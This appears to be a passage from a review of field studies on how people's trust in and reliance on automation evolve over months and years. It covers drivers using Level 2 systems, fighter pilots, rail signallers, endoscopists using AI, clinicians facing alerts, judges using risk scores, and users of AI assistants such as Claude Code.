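By week 4, drivers set off 26% more silent reminders per mile than in week 1 (15% to 38%), or about one every three miles. Escalated reminders fell by 64% (23% to 83%). Drivers had evidently learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something they disliked. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts far more.

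Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back after a reminder in both week 1 and week 4. But once the reminder stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In the periods around silent reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

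The Tesla drivers did face a consequence and adjusted to its timing, so this is not quite learned carelessness. Similarly, if the clerk's software locked her out whenever ten minutes passed without a click on "I have checked", she would soon learn to click every nine minutes, whether or not she had checked the scans.

A reminder is also a poor sign of inattention. In about half of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel when the light began to flash, but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers stopped 3% of the reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The silent reminders also drew drivers' eyes off the road, because the message was on the central screen. Drivers spent 77% of their glance time on the road before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

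The analysts coded only the time around reminders, so the 33-point increase doesn't describe whole trips. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects that driver's learning. The rate of silent reminders hardly changed between weeks 3 and 4, but a month is too short to tell whether it had leveled off.

### New users and experienced ones

A quicker way to study long exposure is to compare people who already have it with people who don't. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two sets of everyday driving videos for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. The drivers in one set were used to their cars' automation. When they used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together, their odds of doing something besides driving were 50% higher than when they drove without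 the systems, and their odds of doing something that occupied their eyes or hands were 80% higher. They also looked away more often and for longer.

Drivers in the other collection, who had less experience with automation, showed the opposite pattern. They did more non-driving tasks when the systems were off, possibly because they did not yet trust the systems, but they tended to be somewhat drowsy when the systems were on.

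The beginners and the veterans in the two collections were different people, so comparing them cannot by itself show that wary beginners become careless with experience. Suppose half of all new owners spend 30% of their automated driving time on other things, the other half spend 10%, and neither half ever changes. If the cautious half give up the system within a year, average distraction among its users rises from 20% to 30%, though nobody has become less careful. The two collections may also differ in cars, roads and the way researchers recruited the drivers.

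Comparing the same driver with the automation on and off removes the differences between people, but drivers decide when to switch it on. They may choose empty, straight stretches where they would have eaten at the wheel anyway. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, reduced this problem by comparing driving with Level 2 active to driving when it was available but inactive. Drivers still did other things more often and for a larger share of the time when it was active. This is better evidence that automation encourages distraction, but it doesn't show how the effect changes with experience.

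Experience may even help drivers when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared users of the system with people who had never used it. Drivers' reactions when it failed depended on how well they understood it, not on how much they trusted it. Their understanding also became more accurate with experience. Beggiato's drivers forgot limits they had not met, so the benefit probably depends on what happens during those months as well as on how long drivers use the system.

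### Steady trust and changing behaviour

These studies seem to conflict. Trust in adaptive cruise control settled within five drives, but the Volvo and Tesla drivers were still changing their behaviour after two weeks or more.

Much of the conflict disappears when exposure is counted in hours instead of weeks. Beggiato's drivers needed three and a half hours for their trust to level off. The Volvo drivers in groups A and B had about 17 minutes of coded driving with Pilot Assist in the whole month. That figure excludes other roads and unusable video, but even if their real use was several times higher, their behaviour was changing while Beggiato's drivers would still have been gaining trust. The Volvo trial therefore can't show that behaviour goes on changing after trust has settled.

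The Tesla trial is better evidence for it. Its drivers averaged several hundred miles with Autopilot, so a typical driver would have passed Beggiato's 185 kilometres (115 miles) in the first week. Silent reminders became more common until the third week. But nobody tracked these drivers' trust week by week, and Autopilot requires more trust than cruise control does.

If drivers' behavior does keep changing after their trust ratings level off, several things could explain it. A driver who has decided that the car steers well has nothing new to report on a questionnaire, but she can keep discovering what she is able to do while it steers. She can also learn the timing of the reminders without changing her opinion of the steering. And Walker's results suggest that a general rating can stay much the same while trust rises in one situation and falls in another.

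Drivers' own accounts are inconclusive. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, cites a study in which users of Level 2 systems engaged in more non-driving activities over time, according to both observation and their own reports. They also said they trusted the automation more and paid more attention to the road.

Reagan and colleagues describe research by McDonnell and colleagues, who measured drivers' mental effort on the same routes before and after six weeks with a study car. At first, driving with partial automation took about as much effort as driving by hand, but after six weeks it took more. Effort with the automation fell over the six weeks only on the less complex of the motorways. If drivers had simply stopped supervising the automation, one would expect driving with it to take less effort than driving by hand, so growing distraction is not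 the only way people adapt.

### Getting used to the car, or to the road

Drivers may multitask more over time because they have got used to the car itself rather than to its automation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers multitasked more over time whether or not the automation was on. The researchers concluded that people may have become more comfortable multitasking in those particular vehicles. Drivers may also have stopped thinking about the cameras recording them, which would produce the same pattern.

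Manual driving in the borrowed Volvos helps show how much of the change could come from getting used to the car. In group A, the odds of distraction rose by a factor of 1.39 without any automation and 3.28 with Pilot Assist. Dividing the second by the first gives a factor of about 2.4 that familiarity with the car can't explain. The same calculation gives about 5 for group B and 0.6 for group C. Familiarity with the car could therefore account for some of group A's change, hardly any of group B's and perhaps all of group C's, though the intervals are so wide that these factors are only rough guides. The Tesla analysis doesn't allow this comparison because it covered only driving with Autopilot on, and Mueller and colleagues say they couldn't separate familiarity with Autopilot from familiarity with the car.

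People also learn where the automation works. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users, most of them men whom she found through online communities for owners and enthusiasts. They described switching the system off when they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather, at lane merges or at roadworks. Some used it only briefly after a software update, to find out what had changed.

This kind of learning can make drivers look more careless than they are. A driver might at first use the automation on equal amounts of easy and difficult road, looking away 20% of the time on the easy parts and never on the difficult ones, for an average of 10%. If a month later she drives the difficult parts herself, her average with the automation on doubles to 20%, even though she looks away no more than before on the easy parts. Researchers can guard against this by comparing how drivers behave on the same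 stretch of road, in similar traffic, early and late in a trial.

Even then, surprises can happen on an easy road. Reagan and colleagues point out that drivers tend to turn to other activities when they see no threat, and that the longer they look away, the more likely a threat is to appear unseen. This does not establish how often looking away leads to a crash, and they consider it unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it.

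### Cameras that watch the eyes

Most of the cars in these studies were early models. The Volvos dated from 2017, and the Teslas had a driver-facing camera that Autopilot did not use for monitoring at the time of the trial. Manufacturers have since added monitoring that tracks the driver's head or eyes. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* describes a project with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on newer systems. The project again compares driving with the automation active to driving with it available but inactive.

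A camera should stop drivers from resting a knee on the wheel to avoid reminders while they read a phone. But the system still allows some time before it issues a reminder, and drivers can learn that interval just as the Tesla drivers learned theirs. To find out whether they do, researchers could time each glance away from the road, week by week, from a driver's first day with the system. If glances increasingly ended just before the reminder was due, that would mean the driver was timing them to the reminder rather than to the traffic.

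## Pilots, signallers, clinicians and judges over months and years

Drivers in the road trials mostly chose when to switch the automation on, but at work somebody else often decides. Air force commanders tell pilots which functions to use, hospitals switch software on and off, and a law can require judges to look at a score. Long-term use of a system at work may therefore reflect the rules as much as the users' own choices.

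Workplace studies also measure different things. The pilots below reported their trust. An observer recorded how signallers relied on their automation, then asked about their trust. The endoscopists' records show their skill when working without AI. Only the studies of computer alerts and risk scores followed reliance itself over time.

### Fighter pilots and a system that pulls up

From 2015 to 2018, researchers surveyed and interviewed American F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, pulls up and then hands control back. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation by one of the researchers, summarises all three years.

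| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | varied widely, moderate at best | moderate to high | very high and universal |
| Pilots who had experienced an activation | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

Even in the third year, two-thirds of the pilots had never felt the system take over, so their trust must have come largely from other people's experience. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first aircraft the system saved, an F-16 over Syria. According to Lyons, the tipping point came in the second year, with a video of the system saving a student pilot. *Automation saves another pilot*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, probably describes the same incident. The student remembered starting a practice fight and then waking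 to his instructor screaming at him to recover.

The evidence from these pilots suggests that one vivid event in somebody else's cockpit can matter more than the events a pilot has experienced firsthand, which are the basis of most theories of exposure. For the clerk, the equivalent would be hearing that the software had once stopped a payment to a fraudster.

Trust rose although the system sometimes pulled up when the pilot was in no danger. These *nuisance activations* had worried test pilots before the system entered service, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended partly on how rare they were. In the second year, operational pilots became more concerned about a new type of nuisance. By the third, engineers were preparing a fix, and pilots could predict the problem and respond to it. Ho and colleagues also found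 that pilots attributed faults to the hardware. A pilot who can blame a sudden pull-up on a broken sensor has less reason to doubt the rest of the system than one who can't explain it.

The rise in trust is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Lyons describes trust in words instead of reporting scores, and does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. The survey lost 65 respondents between the first year and the third. If all 65 had been sceptics, the remaining 77 would have appeared unanimous even if no one had changed their mind. The researchers also passed their results to engineers, who improved the system, so pilots in the third year were rating a somewhat different system from the one rated in the first.

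The plainest form of reliance on Auto-GCAS is leaving it switched on. In the first year, some units flew with it off, and pilots turned it off for formation flights. From the second year, the Air Force instructed pilots to practise with a related function that lets them trigger a recovery themselves. Some of the growth in use therefore came from orders, though the practice also made pilots familiar with the manoeuvre.

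Pilots may also have come to rely on the system in a less obvious way. Chevrons on their display warn them that an activation is near. Ho and colleagues noticed in the first year that this cue might change how pilots fly, and by the third year pilots were using it in strafing (attacking ground targets in low flight). A pilot who breaks off an attack when the chevrons tell him to, instead of at a height he has judged safe, is routinely using a system meant as a last resort. Flight records from before and after the system's introduction could show whether pilots now fly closer to the ground.

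### Signallers after five years or more

British rail signallers have worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS) for decades. The software sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which of two late trains should go first. Signallers rarely switch it off completely. More often, they block it on one stretch of track or set a route before the software does. ARS does not indicate what it will do next, so signallers have to predict it.

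Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers who had each used ARS for at least five years. A researcher sat near each man for 90 minutes and noted his activity every five seconds. Each signaller then rated his agreement with 19 statements about the system.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the screens | 48% | 16% to 73% |
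| Intervening | 9% | 1% to 19% |
| Not signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper | 22% | 4% to 66% |

After five years or more, the signallers were letting the ARS software set most of the routes, although on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that they trusted it. They all agreed that it performed well when trains were running normally, but strongly disagreed that it coped with disruption. Most thought it less competent than themselves.

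The signallers were also still watching. None left his desk for as long as three minutes, and on average they spent about half their time only monitoring. Learned carelessness would predict less watching than this after years of faultless automation, but ARS has faults, and each disruption gives signallers a new reason to watch it. The study didn't include a planted failure, so it doesn't show whether they would have caught one. The observer's presence may also have made them more attentive than usual, or less so, since some of them passed the time by talking to her.

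Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least trusted ARS more and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. The researchers concluded that in real safety-critical systems, understanding may matter more than reliability or competence, which dominate laboratory findings.

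A difference in study design could also reconcile the two sets of results. Laboratory experimenters give some people reliable automation and others unreliable automation, so reliability can affect how much people rely on it. The signallers all had the same dependable system. If nearly all of them rate ARS as equally reliable, those ratings can't explain why one signaller intervenes more than another, even if all of them would abandon the system if it started failing.

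The finding about understanding also rests on only eight people in one group and five in the other. With 19 statements and three activities, the researchers could make 57 comparisons, of which about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, which is too many to dismiss, though any one of them could still be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear, because understanding the software could help people tell when it will manage alone, or leaving it alone could help them understand it by letting them see what it does.

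By chance, the researcher observed three of the signallers twice. One behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently because there was disruption on one of the days. The third intervened far more on one day than on the other, and nobody could explain why, since trains were running smoothly on both. A ninety-minute session is therefore a small sample of how one man works. The study also has no record of how these men worked in their first week or first year, so it can't show whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed neutral since they started.

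### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Suppose the clerk's software breaks down for a day and she has to type in the amounts herself. If she misreads more of them than she used to, she has lost some unaided skill. Employers have reason to worry about both lost skill and reliance, but the two require separate tests, because she could lose that skill and still open every scan on ordinary days, or keep it and open none.

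The best-known field study of unaided skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It measured how often doctors examining the bowel with a camera (colonoscopy) found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This *adenoma detection rate* is a standard measure of quality, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer. In randomised trials, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points.

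Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021. After that, a processor switched it on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

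| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. It fell for most of the doctors. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, but they are too rare to rule out a difference.

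The fall seems very fast for a loss of skill. The data include 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per doctor. The doctors did some others too, including those in the familiarisation period, but the total is still small compared with careers that averaged 27.6 years. They are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. It is easier to believe that they changed how they search, for instance by moving the camera faster because they were used to the software looking for adenomas too. Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance had played a part. The doctors could not rely on the software when it was off, but habits they formed while using it could have carried over.

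In practice, a lost skill differs from a changed habit in how quickly performance recovers. The doctors would still have had the skill if their old detection rate returned the morning after a reminder to search slowly, but would have lost it if the rate recovered only after months of practice.

### Other explanations for the fall

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, notes that the Polish result could also come from a trend over time, a change in patients or the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warned against blaming AI alone, in comments quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

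Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced, compared with 27% lower without the adjustment, so those two differences do not explain the fall. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, and patients with symptoms or earlier polyps differ in how likely they are to have an adenoma.

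Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI but excluding the first 400 after AI was introduced. A doctor who does 74% more examinations in about the same time may hurry or tire, and would then find fewer adenomas even without the software. Since AI arrived at the same time as the extra work, the comparison can't separate their effects. Records from similar doctors who became busier that winter but had no AI would have helped to do so.

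Because the date decided who got AI, staff who knew the AI days could also have booked those days for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find on other days. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but randomising each patient separately would have made it harder.

### Thirteen endoscopists in Norway

A later study looked for the same effect over a longer time. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

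| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. By then, the experienced doctors had each done about 181 colonoscopies with AI, several times the Polish average in the published data. If each assisted examination erodes skill, they should have lost more than the Polish doctors did.

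The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two studies about one time in 14.

The two studies also counted different things. The Polish measure includes tiny adenomas, while the Norwegian one leaves out any polyp under 5 millimetres. If doctors who have used AI search a little less carefully and miss mainly the smallest growths, both studies could be right. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation.

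The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. They were on average about a year and a half further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and might have improved in that time even without AI. Ordinary learning could therefore have masked a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other studies of learners are encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. A search for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI, reported in *Augmentation or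 erosion?*, found only the Polish study.

None of this measures how much doctors rely on the software when it is on. Researchers would need to know how often a doctor moves past a polyp that the software has failed to mark, and whether this becomes more common between the doctor's tenth AI colonoscopy and the hundredth.

### Alerts and scores that people stop following

In some workplaces, reliance falls with time. Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts about things such as drug interactions and overdue tests. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, Embi and Leonard (2012) studied alerts that prompted physicians to consider a patient for a clinical trial. The share they responded to fell gradually over 36 weeks, but never to zero.

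The clinicians' response rate may have fallen because they grew numb to the alert, or because they had already considered most of the suitable patients. In the second case, ignoring the alert would have been sensible.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they received more of them, especially when the alerts repeated what they had already seen about the same patient. They found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert simply because time passed. A high share of alerts that contained nothing new apparently wore clinicians down, and measuring exposure only in months would not capture this.

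Judges in Kentucky showed a similar decline after a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail once the law took effect but drifted back towards their earlier habits over the following years, which a study of only the first few months would have missed.

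The judges had relied on their own judgment for years before they had the score, and they remained free to overrule it, so going back to their old habit took no extra effort. The clerk used to type in the amount, which the software has made unnecessary, and going back to that would take her extra time.

### What decides the direction

Much of the reason the pilots' trust rose is probably that they could see the system's benefit. A pilot saved by the system can describe what happened, and there is video to prove it. Prescribing alerts provide no such evidence, because a patient spared a harmful prescription simply stays well and nobody can tell when the alert made the difference.

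Needless interventions reduce reliance, but the effect doesn't depend only on their number. The pilots tolerated nuisance activations that they could explain and expected engineers to fix. When an alert repeats for the same patient, clinicians have neither an explanation for it nor reason to expect a fix.

The systems also differ in how much effort it takes to go along with them. Auto-GCAS acts unless the pilot prevents it, and route setting continues unless the signaller steps in. An alert has no effect unless a busy clinician reads it and acts on it. If people drift towards whatever takes least effort, reliance should rise where doing nothing means accepting the machine's work, and fall where doing nothing means ignoring it. The clerk's software is of the first kind, because it fills in the amount in advance. This rule also fits the clinicians and the judges, and to some extent the motorway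 drivers. It fits the signallers less well, since they kept watching for half of their time when they could have done less.

People also learn from results, but some results never reach them. A signaller sees within minutes whether a route has delayed a train. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can never learn that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. A judge would learn from this one-sided feedback to distrust low risk scores, even if the scores were accurate. Endoscopists similarly get laboratory results for the polyps they remove, but may not find out about a polyp they missed for years, if at all.

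These influences tend to occur together, so we can't tell from a handful of workplaces how much each one matters. Pilots had the visible benefit, the immediate feedback and the effortless default, while clinicians often had none of them. A hospital could use an ordinary alert system to separate the effect of feedback from that of ease. It could send a random half of its clinicians a monthly note on what happened to patients after they accepted or dismissed an alert, and let a random half of each group accept alerts with a single click. If feedback matters most, the clinicians who get the note should still be responding to alerts after a year, even without the single click.

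## Users of AI assistants over repeated use

People mostly decide for themselves how to use a chatbot or coding assistant, whereas hospitals and air forces often decide how their staff use a system. The companies that run these assistants can log every request and click, so they have months of records on more people than any laboratory could recruit. The logs rarely show whether a user read an answer before accepting it, or whether the answer was right.

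### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such logs to study Claude Code, the company's program for writing software. Claude Code is an *agent*, an AI system that can act through tools. It can edit files and run commands. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, the stretch of work between one stop and the next.

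| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two rows together as a change of strategy, although the first row alone would suggest that people supervise the agent less as they get used to it. On this reading, new users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The clerk would make a similar change if she stopped opening scans and instead watched the list of outgoing payments to halt any that looked odd.

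Interruptions can become more common even if nobody watches more closely. Suppose that people, regardless of experience, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If sessions contain similar numbers of turns, a group that uses automatic approval in 20% of sessions will interrupt 5% of turns, and a group that uses it in 40% will interrupt 9%. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but they reproduce both of Anthropic's figures, so the whole increase could come from people using automatic approval more often. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show whether it does.

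Neither row shows how many mistakes users miss. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied a correction or missing technical context. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Many interruptions therefore did not catch a mistake. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Four extra interruptions per hundred turns may be enough or far too few, depending on how many of those turns contained a mistake.

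Interventions by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits the rule that people should check a better system less. It does not necessarily conflict with the customer figures, which compare users by experience rather than by date.

### Five sessions a day

Anthropic describes the growth of automatic approval as gradual and interprets it as a sign of accumulating trust. But it published the analysis on 18 February 2026 and included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. As with new and experienced drivers, the difference may reflect which people continue. If 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do, and 10 of the 20 but only 15 of the 80 reach their 750th session,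 automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits.

Anthropic can link one user's sessions together, so it could follow the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th. A larger sample wouldn't help by itself. For example, a later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each.

The company is also studying a product that it sells. It recommends against rules that would make people approve every action, and the finding that experienced users supervise differently supports that recommendation. The company used its own model to judge which tasks had succeeded, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. They acknowledge several other weaknesses, including that the default setting pushes newcomers towards manual approval and that experienced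 users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

### Chess players and an almost faultless adviser

In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied the problem of who chooses to use AI. On the free chess site Lichess, players can ask the program Stockfish to analyse a finished game and show the best move in each position. Magnus Carlsen, at his peak, would expect to win about 12 games in 1,000 against Stockfish. The study covers 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against practice bots, up to each person's fiftieth game. Players who reached their fiftieth game took 53 days on average.

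Players asked for an analysis of only 15% of their games, although it was free and highly reliable. They asked after 21% of wins but only 11% of losses, even though they had more to learn from losses.

People who had analysed their losses later played slightly better, and those who had analysed their wins played slightly worse. Both effects disappeared once Riedl and Bogert controlled for motivation. They concluded that motivated players would have improved without the program.

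That correction depends partly on the researchers' debatable assumption that a player first uses the analysis when she learns it exists, so that the timing is unrelated to her motivation. But a player may first try the feature in the week she starts to take chess seriously. The finding about who asks for help is therefore more certain than the finding that the help has no effect.

A minor result in the same study bears more directly on exposure. Riedl and Bogert compared earlier and later games by each of the 8,304 players who asked for analysis of some games but not others. The number of games a player had already played made practically no difference to whether they asked (coefficient 0.00, standard error 0.02), so these players did not come to depend on the program more over time. But reviewing a finished game is different from following advice on a move still to be made, and the site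 does not require anyone to play faster or analyse less.

### High reliance from the start

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones and Wong, 2026), people got advice from conversational assistants that were right all of the time, half of the time or never. Reliance tended to be high in the early trials and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. People with the accurate assistant relied on it from the start rather than learning to do so gradually.

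Most theories of error-free use expect people to start out careful. Someone who relies heavily on an assistant from her first question has little room to rely on it more, so her behaviour can stay the same for months and give researchers no evidence of how she learns. Participants may also bring habits from outside the laboratory. Jones and Wong note that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. A participant's first session with an experimental chatbot may follow a year of using a similar one, and an experimenter who doesn't ask about that year can't measure the participant's exposure.

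In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology asked people to estimate jail terms for 20 criminal cases with help from an AI model of high or low accuracy. With the accurate model, participants' reported trust rose over the 20 cases, but their willingness to follow the advice held steady.

Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds an experiment in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks. Across her studies, trust and reliance again changed differently over time. Early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour, so when the AI's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a while. People also tolerated a system's errors better as they became familiar with it.

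Growing tolerance of an AI's errors could help or harm people, depending on how they treat the AI at first. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that people overreact to occasional errors by an AI that performs well overall. Tolerance corrects that overreaction, but for people who began by accepting everything, as many of Jones and Wong's participants did, it removes one of the few things that might have made them more careful.

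### Planners after several years

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They had the longest experience of AI advice in this group of studies, and they trusted the system despite its faults.

The planners also overrode correct decisions by the system to protect their colleagues' well-being. A plan can be the best one by the system's criteria and still give a driver a miserable week, and a planner who changes it for that reason is judging it by a wider standard. A usage log would record the change as a failure to follow good advice, whereas an interview can bring out the reason for it. Interviews are a poor way to establish how trust grew, though, because people have to recall how they felt years earlier, and colleagues who never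 came to trust the system may have moved to other jobs.

People can also keep using an assistant without trusting it in any ordinary sense. Participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) rejected the idea that an AI could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They weighed how using a chatbot made them feel against the inaccuracy of its answers, and kept using it when they felt that it let them do more.

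Frequent use of an AI assistant is only weak evidence that people believe its answers. Accepting a chatbot's answers is also different from depending on it emotionally, which several of the longer chatbot trials measured. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every evening and still check what it tells her about medicines, while a clerk may copy its answers all day without feeling anything for it. The two could be connected, since Jones and Wong suggest that attachment to a chatbot might make people easier to persuade. Testing this would require measuring attachment and the acceptance of wrong answers in the same people.

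### Six months with a changing group

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The first wave had 21 people, the second 36 and the third 23. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and the share who followed a routine of thinking, searching the internet, asking ChatGPT and then working on the answer rose from 14.3% to 39.1%.

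Between the first and third waves, the number of daily users rose from 11 of 21 participants to 22 of 23, and the number following the routine from three to nine. At least 15 people joined for the second wave, and at least 13 of that wave's 36 participants did not take part in the third. If all 11 original daily users stayed and 11 newcomers already used AI daily when they joined, the total would have reached 22 without anyone using AI more often. Many participants probably did start using it daily during those months, but comparing the waves can't show how many.

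Participants also solved four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation task. Accuracy fell with difficulty, from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and then 47.8% on the hardest. These percentages correspond to 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, and 11 out of 23. The first wave had 21 participants and the third had 23, so the drop on the hardest problem may partly reflect different people. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot study and ran no statistical tests.

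The paper's most useful findings for the study of checking are that belief in the solution to the hardest problem exceeded actual accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and that people were less sure they could prove a solution than that it was correct. Many believed the answer even though they apparently knew they couldn't check it.

### A month of arguing about the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*) tested whether discussing news with a helpful chatbot makes people better at judging it on their own. In each of three phases over a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, then discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds. The chatbot searched the web for evidence and tried to talk people out of wrong answers. Afterwards, participants judged four new items without help.

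Conversations with the AI improved accuracy by 21% on average. But on the unaided test that followed, people did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start, mostly because they failed to spot fakes. Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation over time.

That ability should also have affected the unaided first judgements people gave before each conversation, but those did not change significantly over the month. If people had lost a skill, both measures should have fallen. Perhaps they tried less hard just after getting the chatbot's help, or the later items were more difficult. All 67 people used the chatbot, so there was no group that took the same tests without it. It is safer to conclude that people gained no measurable skill over the month than that they lost one. The same caution applied to the Polish endoscopists.

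The study doesn't show whether people would have followed the chatbot when it was wrong. Before the study began, the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 items and removed the six it misjudged, so participants discussed only items it had judged correctly. This was sensible in a study of learning, but it meant that people received nearly perfect advice for a month from a chatbot that had misjudged about one item in nine.

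### The same name on a different system

A machine that monitors gauges changes little between its first month and its sixth, but the company behind an AI assistant can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the interface. Users are then left to apply their experience with the old model to the new one.

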